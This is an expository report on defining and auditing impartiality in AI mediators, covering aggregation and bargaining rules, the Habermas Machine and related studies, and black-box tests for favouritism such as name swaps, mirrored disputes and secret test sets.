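When a mediator has several candidate texts, an aggregation rule turns the parties' scores or rankings into one winner. The choice of rule can decide who gets their way. Suppose three people on side A and two on side B score three statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each person on side A | Each person on side B | Sum of all five scores | Lowest score | Average of the two sides' means |
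|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **32** | 1 | 5.5 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 31 | **5** | **6** |
| Z | 4 | 7 | 26 | 4 | 5.5 |

Adding all the scores picks X. So does pairwise majority voting, which compares the statements two at a time, because all three people on side A prefer X to both Y and Z, and they outnumber the two people on side B. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks Y, which nobody scores below 5. Averaging the two sides' mean scores also picks Y, by 6 to 5.5.

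None of these rules uses anyone's name, so a mediator could follow any of them and pass a swap test. Whether X favours side A depends on whether people or sides should count equally. Adding and voting weight people equally, while averaging the sides' means weights the sides equally. Under averaging, each person on the smaller side counts one and a half times as much as each person on the larger side.

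Equal weight per person suits a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people recruited to deliberate on public policy. Members take part as individuals, and part of the organisers' aim is to learn how many of them hold each view. Tessler and colleagues describe political equality as counting everyone's voice equally. If sides counted equally instead, two dissenters in a group of a hundred would have as much influence as the other 98. The Habermas Machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after participants criticised its drafts, it gave minorities more influence than equal weight per person allows.

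Giving each side equal weight suits a two-party dispute better than giving each person equal weight. A company may send six people to meet one former employee, and could send ten if numbers helped. Each side can also refuse to sign. Side B scores X at 1, so it would probably reject X even though X wins the vote, and the mediation would fail.

Stray and colleagues propose a definition of impartiality that they call maximum equal approval. They rule out any reply if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining replies, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They defend treating the sides equally on the grounds that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust. They also allow for approval in proportion to each side's numbers where that seems more appropriate.

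In the example, their rule picks Y, because the gap between the sides is 2 points, against 9 for X and 3 for Z. If everyone on side B were harder to please and gave each statement one point less, the gaps would become 10 for X, 3 for Y and 2 for Z. Z would then win, and side B would have gained by being harder to please. Averaging the sides' means would still pick Y, so a specification has to name the exact rule, not just "balanced approval".

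Rules that use scores also assume that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's. Tessler and colleagues question this assumption and note that weighing preferences this way may reward exaggeration. If one person on side B scored Y at 7 instead of 5, Y would win the sum by 33 to 32. Majority voting resists exaggeration because, like the Habermas Machine, it uses only the order of preference, but this means it cannot take into account how much side B dislikes X.

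### Gains over the fallback

Equal gain compares a deal with what each party would have if the talks failed. It appeals to negotiators because a voluntary agreement has to beat the fallback for both of them. Economists call an outcome in which everyone gains the same amount the egalitarian solution, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares it with several others. For the seller who would accept $80 and the buyer who would pay $100, the egalitarian solution is a price of $90.

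Fallbacks can also change the result of the vote. If having no agreement is worth 2 points to each person on side A and 5 to each person on side B, then with Y each person on side A gains 5 points and each person on side B gains nothing. With Z, each person on both sides gains 2. Each of the three statements is now the impartial choice under some reasonable definition.

Most disputes are about more than money, so a tester needs another unit to measure outcomes. In the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, people played a seller who had quarrelled with a buyer over a basketball jersey. Each seller divided 100 points among four aims: refusing a refund, having the buyer's bad review removed, keeping a review of the buyer, and receiving an apology. An AI system played the buyer with fixed priorities. The researchers multiplied the points on each issue by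 how fully the party got its way, and scored walking away as zero.

With the average seller's priorities, a full refund and the withdrawal of both reviews, without apologies, would give the buyer 73 points and the seller about 30. If a partial refund counts as half, replacing the full refund with one would give the buyer about 45 points and the seller about 50. The second deal is much closer to equal, but the total falls from 103 points to 94.

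Scoring a walkaway as zero for both parties assumes that failure is equally bad for both, which it rarely is. Stated priorities also change. When the participants restated theirs after the dispute, the correlation with their earlier answers averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order of priorities.

Requiring both sides to gain equally can reduce their total gain. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) examines trades in which each side keeps its valuation private, and finds that mechanisms that require equal gains cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the total gain that the best truthful mechanism would achieve. Parties may therefore prefer a definition of impartiality that allows some inequality in exchange for a larger total gain.

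The Nash solution does this by choosing the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of the most it could have gained. Suppose each party could gain up to 100 points, and each point the first party gains reduces the second party's gain by half a point. The Nash solution gives them 100 and 50, a product of 5,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each, a product of about 4,400. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly to one party's bargaining advantage.

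*Rational Bargaining* (2026) reports that applied economists commonly assume the Nash solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. The paper itself argues for a looser standard, in which a fair arbitrator gives everyone equal consideration but need not make their expected outcomes equal. That is a sensible ideal, but a tester would have to make "consideration" measurable. The Nash solution has the practical advantage that the parties don't need a common unit for their gains, because doubling all of one party's gains does not change which deal has the largest product.

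### When the parties are unequal

Svensson's account of Sri Lanka suggests that treating unequal parties alike can preserve the stronger one's advantage. Giving each party an hour doesn't help them equally when one has brought three lawyers and the other has never read a contract. A rule of equal gain has the same problem. If the seller finds another buyer at $90, the price that splits the gain equally rises from $90 to $95. In the vote, side B's better fallback moved the choice from Y to Z. A spouse who can afford years in court has a better fallback than one who can't, so a rule of equal gain gives that spouse better terms.

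The usual reply is that impartiality has never required identical treatment. The model law on mediation from UNCITRAL (2018), the UN commission that drafts model trade laws, requires mediators to "maintain fair treatment of the parties" and to consider the circumstances of the case. *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), from AFCC, an association of family court professionals, goes further by requiring mediators to address anything that might undermine a party's ability to take part, such as domestic abuse, a language barrier or financial pressure. Under these standards, if only one party has a lawyer present, the mediator should consider the disparity and may pause the session, bring in support or end the mediation.

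These measures help the weaker party take part without changing the terms in its favour. Software can provide them under a rule fixed in advance, such as giving any party without a lawyer a plain-language explanation of every clause and two extra days to reply. A swap test can still check this rule because it applies to whichever party meets the condition.

This reply is limited because good explanations do not improve a poor party's fallback. Someone who thinks the fallback itself is unjust, for instance because the other side seized the disputed land, will reject equal gain altogether. The parties could instead measure gains from what the law entitles each of them to. But if that baseline ignores the stronger party's real alternatives, that party can do better by leaving, and in many disputes the parties disagree about the legal entitlements themselves.

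### What mediators do without a rule

Much of a mediator's work has no agreed rule to test. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, who averaged almost 14 years' experience. American mediators typically train for about 40 hours, and the interviewees often met situations their training had not covered. A workplace mediator whom the researchers call Zara said, "Sometimes I'll break rules if it feels right," and she had done so in front of her boss and been praised afterwards.

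Some departures were deliberate judgements about what a party needed. Ana, a divorce mediator, accepts some cases with signs of domestic violence if the affected person clearly wants to proceed. Such a client may knowingly give up things she could win in court to get out of the marriage sooner through mediation. A test of equal gain that counted only property would classify the client's settlement as unfair.

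The mediators also disagreed about when to step in. Stephen recalled a husband who wanted his wife to get nothing. He worked on the husband until the couple reached an agreement that Stephen considered fair. Sophie, who also mediates divorces, thinks pushing an agreement oversteps her role. "Who am I to be telling them how they should resolve their situation?" she asked. Both could call themselves impartial, but anyone writing a specification of impartiality would have to choose between their approaches.

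Even when mediators agree on the aim, a rule may target the wrong conduct. Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school and brought in Jose, a junior colleague who shared the Central American students' language and background. The Central American students began speaking Spanish slang with him. Jose became emotionally involved and started telling them that what they had said and done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled.

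Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI agent that would warn mediators when they strayed from an agreed plan. It would have flagged the slang as a breach of neutrality, although they consider the slang necessary for building rapport. Nobody has built or tested this agent, but words that build trust with one party can lose the trust of the other, and which effect matters more becomes clear only during the session.

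The interviews show that mediators often improvise, but they don't show whether the improvisation is impartial. They record only what mediators remember and are willing to tell, and nobody asked anyone who may have lost out when Zara broke a rule. Bias is also hard to detect in unwritten judgement. A specification can therefore let the mediator decide how and when to ask questions, but limit how far the mediator's results may favour either party over many disputes.

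### What the written specification should contain

A specification needs four elements: a definition, a tolerance, a test set and a rule about who may change them. For a dispute between a supplier and a customer, it might contain the following:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Proposals shall give both parties equal gains over having no deal, according to priorities that each states in confidence. Exchanging the parties' names shall not change the gains for either role. |
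| Tolerance | An average gap of at most 5 points out of 100, and at most 10 in any category of dispute. |
| Test set | 400 invented supply disputes, half from each party, which the vendor does not see before the test. |
| Changes | Only by both parties together, in writing, followed by a new test. |

The definition should separate firm requirements from matters of judgement, as AFCC's standards do. In those standards, "shall" leaves the mediator no discretion, "should" allows a departure only for a very strong reason, and "may" leaves the choice to professional judgement. Only the "shall" requirements need a pass mark. For the rest, the mediator could record each departure and its reason.

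The definition needs a tolerance because no mediator will produce a gap of exactly zero. The tolerance must apply to each category as well as to the overall average, because opposite leans can cancel out. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the standard replies of Grok, xAI's model, had an average gap of only 0.01 between the liberal and conservative sides, even though they leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

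The tolerance also determines how many test disputes the parties need. If the gap typically varies by 20 points from one dispute to the next, 100 disputes give a margin of error of about 4 points. The measured gap would then have to be 1 point or less for the parties to be reasonably confident that the true gap is under 5. With 400 disputes, the margin falls to about 2 points, and a measured gap of 3 would be enough. Each category contains fewer disputes, so the example uses a wider tolerance for categories.

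The test set should resemble the real dispute closely enough that both parties accept the results as relevant. Each party should contribute cases, since each knows best where it fears bias, and should be able to challenge the other's cases before the test begins.

The vendor and the operator should not be able to change the specification on their own. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an agent priced per agreement may come to favour whichever party can decide fastest, and an operator paid that way would have a reason to loosen the tolerance. The parties can reasonably update their priorities and fallbacks during the talks, because good mediation often changes what people want, but changing the definition of impartiality would make the earlier test results irrelevant. UNCITRAL's model law sets a useful limit even on joint changes. The parties may vary or exclude almost any of its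 rules on how mediation works, but not the mediator's duty to treat them fairly.

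## Building a mediator that writes consensus statements

The Habermas Machine shows one way to build a mediator that meets a precise definition of impartiality. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, and described the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

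### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine is a caucus mediator. Its users work in groups of about five and never exchange a word with each other. A group spends about 15 minutes on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
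3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. An ordinary program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. The system runs steps 2 to 4 several times to produce a shortlist.
5. The group members rank the shortlist themselves, and their own votes decide which statement goes forward.
6. Each person privately criticises that statement. The system repeats the process using the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the group members say whether they prefer the first or the revised statement.

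Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model, which has 70 billion weights, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the prediction model, which has 1.4 billion, on earlier participants' rankings. It reads one person's opinion and a candidate statement, and gives the statement a score. The gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer statement A to statement B:

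P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that the person will prefer A 73% of the time. With a two-point gap, this rises to 88%.

The counting program uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A language model's drafts can be near-copies of each other, and this method stops them from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five people prefer any of three near-identical drafts to a fourth, but each has a different favourite, while the other two people prefer the fourth. If only first choices counted, each near-copy would get one vote and the fourth draft would win with two. In pairwise comparisons, every near-copy beats the fourth draft by three votes to two.

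The researchers also tested versions of the machine with components removed. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper on AI and deliberation that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. A mediator of this kind therefore depends heavily on a model's predictions of what each party wants.

### Where bias can enter

Voters can only choose from the drafts they are given. If all 16 drafts supported a lower voting age and differed only in the safeguards, opponents could influence only the safeguards. The Habermas Machine avoided exact duplicates but had no other mechanism to prevent this. Tessler and colleagues recommend that the drafts as a set reflect the group's opinions in proportion, while individual drafts lean further one way or the other so that voters have real alternatives.

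Errors in the predicted rankings can also change the result. If three of five people prefer X to Y and the model gets one of the three wrong, Y wins three votes to two, even though the program counted every vote correctly. Such errors could affect some groups more than others. The training sample, for example, came entirely from the UK and included too few people over 65. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when the model is unsure. In a dispute, each party could see the predictions about itself without learning anything about the other. This would protect it against wrong predictions, whether accidental or caused by sabotage.

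The count is the easiest part to check. The Schulze method is public, so each party could recount the votes with its own software. However, a recount would not reveal skewed drafts or predictions. It also takes the aggregation rule as given, so the parties should agree on that rule beforehand.

The drafting model can also favour someone during revision, because it determines how much of each criticism to adopt. A person who writes a specific objection also gives the model more information than one who writes "I don't like this". Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI coach could help people express their views, but they warn that one-to-one coaching carries its own risk of manipulation.

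### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random as the mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and promised a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members then compared the human's statement with the machine's, with no round of criticism first, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, and length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for this. The machine's lead was modest, and it was over motivated amateurs rather than professional mediators, whom the experiment did not include.

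Criticism improved the statements. In three further cohorts totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, after they had put in more effort. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

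The researchers measured division with an index of group agreement, the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60, so one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the index by 40 points. After a session with the machine, the index was about eight points higher on average, which is equivalent to one person making that move in every fifth discussion. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

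Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their agreement did not rise. The convergence therefore came from the mediation and not just from learning what others thought. But it may not require AI, since opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds that human mediators won.

Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

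| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker. Opinion on Brexit did not move at all.

### What the results show about impartiality

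On their own, these results are weak evidence of impartiality, because a mediator that talked every minority into giving up would also increase agreement. The most direct evidence comes from 155 outside raters, who judged the machine's and the human mediators' statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement fairly summarised the group's opinions, included the minority view or was polarising.

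Tessler and colleagues nevertheless write in the article's one-page summary that external judges rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness". In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that its statements "were perceived as more impartial" than those of human mediators. Among the outside ratings, the closest support for these claims is the rating about the writer's own opinion, which is relevant to impartiality but narrower. It is also fairly weak evidence. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still appear about 3% of the time, and the raters judged nine qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. A strict correction for this would require a figure below 0.6%. The ratings therefore give a sceptical party no good reason to think the machine's summaries are fairer than an amateur's, though they do not prove that the two are equally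 fair.

The researchers also measured how much influence minorities had. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers, and located it on a line running from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the position of each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A mediator that treated the two sides equally would give minority opinions a weight of 0.5, so whether these figures show impartiality depends on the definition the parties have chosen.

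The measure is also imprecise. Positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed. Because the measure reduces a text to a single position, it may not distinguish a statement that adopts a minority's demand from one that only politely acknowledges it.

A model with political leanings could have caused the shifts in the assembly. Four of the five were towards positions that the British left tends to favour, so a conservative might well suspect this. The researchers tested whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side also moved further towards that side. The estimated effect, 0.11, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they concluded that bias in the model did not drive the shifts. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the result fits an effect of 0.22 exactly as well as it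 fits no effect. The test would also miss a statement that took a balanced position but presented one side's reasons more persuasively.

The developer ran all of these checks. The researchers preregistered their main analyses and published the questions and participants' feedback, so outsiders can redo much of the work, though a hostile party would still want to choose its own tests.

The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, not adversaries, and the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The machine also relies on people stating their opinions sincerely. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

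### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with much higher stakes. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 peace activists took part in a series of online dialogues. They were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers knew that participants would suspect the other side of being able to influence the results, and they designed the process to withstand that suspicion.

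Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. Participants anonymously wrote statements in their own languages and voted on a sample of other people's. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest, much as the Habermas Machine predicts rankings. The organisers then used two methods to find statements with support on every side. One scored each statement by the level of agreement in the group that agreed with it least. The other came from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X. This method separates a statement's general appeal from its slant, so a statement doesn't score well just because many people on one side like it.

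OpenAI's GPT-4 merged the selected statements into a short list, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Native speakers checked the wording, and representatives of each side reviewed the list. Everyone then voted on it. The organisers counted the votes without AI and gave each group equal influence, whatever its size.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. The dialogue also produced five messages to people in the region. The least supported, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, had at least 84% agreement in every group.

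People settled some problems that the software could not. Israeli Jews had said that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed this, some objected that it would stop participants from explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that participants could explain the attack's causes but not claim that it was morally right. That distinction made the later joint dialogue easier.

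The project had no control group, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. The participants had also chosen to join and already worked for peace, so they could reach agreement more easily than their governments could. To prevent misuse, the organisers did not publish each group's results separately, so outsiders cannot see whether one side liked the statements much more than another.

The final vote is still a valuable safeguard, because participants can tell whether they agree with a sentence without trusting GPT-4 or the ranking software. But they can judge only the sentences that reach them. If the software had dropped a demand that mattered to Palestinians and that most Israelis would have accepted, the vote would not have revealed the omission. A party could check for omissions if it received the full list of statements and the reason each excluded statement was dropped.

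### Quarrels over a purchase

Mediators often face two people who are angry with each other. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues used recorded role-plays of the dispute over a basketball jersey. They showed 106 observers a dispute with two interventions, one by GPT-4 and one by an untrained person, without saying which was which. GPT-4's intervention was preferred by 71 observers, and the person's by 35. This does not show that GPT-4's intervention would have helped, because GPT-4 never spoke to the people in the dispute.

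In a second study, untrained people mediated 98 live disputes, and the researchers later worked out when a language model would have intervened. Talks failed in 11% of the disputes where the human's timing was closer to the model's, and in 29% of the others. The difference may be due more to the disputes than to the mediators. In a calm conversation, neither a human nor a model has much reason to step in, so their timing will match, and calm conversations are also more likely to end in agreement.

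*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* goes further by letting GPT-5 mediate live. Its 164 human sellers faced the AI buyer with GPT-5, an untrained person or nobody mediating. GPT-5 reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators, and it suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the two sides gain more in total when their priorities left room for a trade, but that result was only marginally significant.

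GPT-5 knew both sides' priorities and had instructions to be neutral, but the results provide little evidence of whether it was, because the total gain is the same whether the two sides share the points equally or one side gets nearly all of them. Only the seller was human, so the experiment also cannot show how two people would judge the same mediator.

### Simulated disputes

Recruiting people is slow, so several research groups have built benchmarks in which language models play the parties as well as the mediator. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, used six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School and varied how the parties behaved. They compared talks without a mediator, talks with a generic AI mediator, and talks with one that looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions and faulty reasoning before it spoke. An AI judge estimated how many percentage points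 consensus rose during the talks:

| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially aware mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no mediator, the socially aware one added almost 4 points both when the parties were accommodating and when they were competing. For competing parties, who made the least progress on their own, that was an increase of more than half. When the parties were avoiding difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. The differences are uncertain because each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, and because GPT-4.1 was both the mediator and the judge. However, human annotators agreed with the judge 91% of the time about which of two passages showed more consensus.

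Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built 40 scenarios from real conflicts and kept only those that simulated parties had failed to resolve in three attempts. They measured how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed:

Consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) / (1 − consensus without)

If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the gain is 0.2/0.6, or a third. The best of eight leading models achieved a gain of about a third in June 2026. Performance varied sharply with conditions such as the parties' emotional reactivity and cultural background. A mediator that works better for some cultures than for others may be a problem for impartiality as well as skill. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that current models struggle to mediate legal disputes.

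These consensus scores do not measure which party gave way. If a simulated tenant drops every demand, the score rises just as it would if the tenant and the landlord met halfway. A developer who trained a mediator to score well could produce one that pressures whichever party yields more easily.

The benchmarks already contain much of what testers would need to measure impartiality. In SoCRATES, each party has private priorities totaling 100 points, and the evaluator records where each party stands on each topic, so a tester could calculate what each side gained. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compares the points of contention that an AI mediator identifies with a list made by human annotators. If testers split that list by party, they could see whether the mediator overlooks more of one side's points.

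The choice of judge matters too. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), a study of online arguments, used three language models to propose principles for judging mediation in each conversation and a fourth to merge them. This is efficient, but a party that distrusts language models would have little reason to accept principles written by them.

### Should the mediator write the agreement?

The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues began with sentences participants had written, whereas the Habermas Machine writes its own. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference is important because AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already expressed supports human deliberation, while AI that generates consensus statements risks replacing it. They worry that a system could manufacture agreement by persuasion, since messages written by language models change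 people's views on policy about as effectively as messages written by humans. They also cite research showing that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the inputs. An AI mediator might therefore favour a party because it read that party's submission first.

Other critics question whether agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the machine isolates people from each other and that its developers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents. He adds that people who believe AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically. A mediator's reputation for impartiality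 could therefore make any bias harder to notice.

The developers reply that a group statement can record agreement on one point and disagreement on another, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Tessler and colleagues also stress that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome. The developers accept that people who never meet may miss the trust and empathy that can come from talking in person.

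In practice, the two approaches overlap. Even in the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, software chose which statements to keep and GPT-4 reworded them. For verification, the most important difference is whether a party can trace the text to its source. A party can compare the final version with a participant's original sentence, which has an author and a record of votes, but has to judge a sentence composed by a model on its content alone because it has no such history.

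But a mediator that only finds existing agreement will miss some good deals. Konya and colleagues point out that vague statements attract support from all sides more easily than specific ones, so searching for agreement tends to produce bland results. Many settlements also combine concessions that would not win both sides' support separately. In the jersey dispute, the seller might give a partial refund only if the buyer withdrew a bad review, and the buyer might withdraw it only for a refund, so someone has to propose the exchange. Konya and colleagues suggest that AI could draft such combinations, provided that the participants vote on the final text.

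A vote, like the right to reject a proposal, protects a party only from terms it considers worse than no deal. In the sale with limits of $80 and $100, both parties would vote for a price of $98, even though it favours the seller. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options instead of one, which would show the parties that other terms are possible. In a dispute over price, however, the range of options would also give each party a clue to the other's secret limit.

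## Testing the mediator for favouritism from the outside

A party that can only send disputes to an AI mediator and read its replies can still test it for favouritism, using what auditors call a black-box audit. It makes sense to start with tests that need only a computer and leave those that need many human judges until last.

### Exchanging names, nationalities and languages

A swap test takes little effort and doesn't require the tester to decide who deserves what. Suppose an Egyptian company is selling to an Ethiopian one. The seller would accept as little as $80, the buyer would pay up to $100, and the mediator, knowing both limits, proposes $93. The tester then makes the seller Ethiopian and the buyer Egyptian, changes nothing else, and gets a proposal of $89. Compared with an even split at $90, the Egyptian company did $3 better as the seller and $1 better as the buyer, so the mediator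 favoured it by $2 on average. The mediator also favoured sellers by $1 on average, since the average proposal was $91.

One pair of runs proves little, because language models pick their words partly at random and might have proposed $93 and $89 for two identical disputes. The tester has to run each version at least twice to see how much the proposals vary when nothing has changed. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how a Princeton University team used this design just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A browser extension put election questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured the Democratic or Republican side, without being told which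 setting had produced it. The researchers then took the gap between answers from different settings and subtracted the usual gap between two answers from the same setting.

In these preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. An AI mediator with the same tendency would lean toward whichever side it was talking to in caucus. These leans would cancel out when averaged across both sides, but each side would still leave more confident in its case.

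The tester has to swap the accounts as well as the names in the documents. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that, even with memory off, a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location. The team worked through real accounts because the ChatGPT that people use comes with instructions and tools that the bare model lacks. A party should likewise test the mediation service it will use, with the operator's instructions in place.

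Some disputes are hard to test by swapping the parties' positions. Ethiopia lies upstream of Egypt, and a submission that reversed this would contradict nearly everything in a model's training data about the Nile. Testers would need an invented dispute, perhaps over a canal, in which either country could plausibly hold either position.

The effect of language needs to be tested in separate runs, in which each party writes in its own language, then in the other's, and then both write in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language. If Amharic submissions consistently led to worse terms than Arabic ones, Ethiopia would be at a disadvantage even if the cause were poor comprehension rather than favouritism.

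### Reversing the merits

In the sale, the tester could see the tilt toward sellers only because they knew both the buyer's and the seller's limits, and so knew the even split. Most disputes have no such benchmark, and a swap test alone misses a tilt toward a role, such as seller. To check for one, the tester can use a mirrored dispute, which keeps the roles but reverses the merits.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about a deposit. In one version of the case, the tenant has dated photographs showing that the damage was there before she moved in. In the other, the landlord has equally good evidence that the tenant caused it. The mediator proposes returning 70% of the deposit to the tenant in the first version and 40% in the second. An impartial mediator that gave the tenant 70% in the first version would give the landlord 70% in the second, leaving her with 30%. Her average share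 across the two versions is 55% instead of 50%, a tilt of 5 points toward tenants.

The calculation assumes the evidence is equally strong in both versions. Testers can check this by asking people from each side to rate the evidence without telling them whom it supports. They can then drop any pair on which the ratings differ much.

### Checking restatements and proposals

The next test compares how accurately the mediator restates each side's position. Each party divides its submissions into separate points, such as the date on which the heating failed, and counts how many the mediator's summary omits or distorts. Suppose each party supplies 50 submissions with ten points apiece, and the mediator gets 30 of A's 500 points wrong (6%) and 55 of B's (11%). If errors were independent, a mediator equally accurate for both sides would produce a gap that large only about 0.5% of the time. In practice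 errors cluster in particular submissions, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Software can do the counting, but it makes mistakes. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract the parties' positions from simulated negotiations, human annotators judged 83.5% of the results correct and 11% wrong, and were unsure about the rest. The 11% error rate is more than twice the gap between A and B in the example. If the software misread mainly one side's points, it could create a false gap, so people from both sides should check a sample. A party also can't assume that a larger model will represent it better. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's small prediction model, which they had trained for that task, outperformed a large general-purpose model.

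The tester can also measure where proposals fall between the two opening positions:

Position = (proposal − A's opening) / (B's opening − A's opening)

A score of 0 gives A everything it asked for, and 1 gives B everything. In the lease dispute, ChatGPT recommended $275,000, which scores 0.36 between the guarantor's $120,000 and the landlord's $550,000. Had the landlord opened at $700,000, the same recommendation would have scored 0.27 and looked more favourable to the guarantor. A mediator that always split the difference would score a perfect 0.5 while rewarding whoever made the more extreme demand.

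A test that changes one party's opening figure and keeps the facts the same is more informative. If raising the landlord's demand by $100,000 adds $30,000 to the mediator's proposal, but lowering the guarantor's offer by $100,000 reduces it by only $10,000, the mediator responds more to the landlord's posturing.

### Blind ratings by both sides

People can notice a slanted phrase that no formula measures. Because partisans often see even neutral parties as hostile, the tester should ask them to compare two proposals rather than judge one. Each rater reads two proposals for the same dispute, one from the AI mediator and one from a human mediator both parties respect, and chooses the one that treats their own side better. If 60% of party A's raters choose the AI's proposal and only 40% of party B's do, the AI's proposal leans toward A relative to the human's. An editor should first make the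 proposals similar in length and layout, or raters may guess which one the AI wrote.

### Why each party needs its own secret tests

All these tests are less useful if the vendor knows the disputes beforehand, because it could train the model to handle those disputes impartially. It might even do so by accident if the disputes were on the internet when it collected training data. Each party should therefore write its own test set and keep it secret, even from the other party, which might pass it to the vendor. Each party can also look for slights that an outsider might miss, such as whether a draft calls Egypt's share of the Nile a right or a claim.

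Secrecy also lets a party cheat by running 1,000 disputes and publishing only the 50 in which it did worst. To rule this out, each party can put its disputes and scoring rule in a file before the test and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. After the test, the party releases the file and all the results, and the other party recalculates the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

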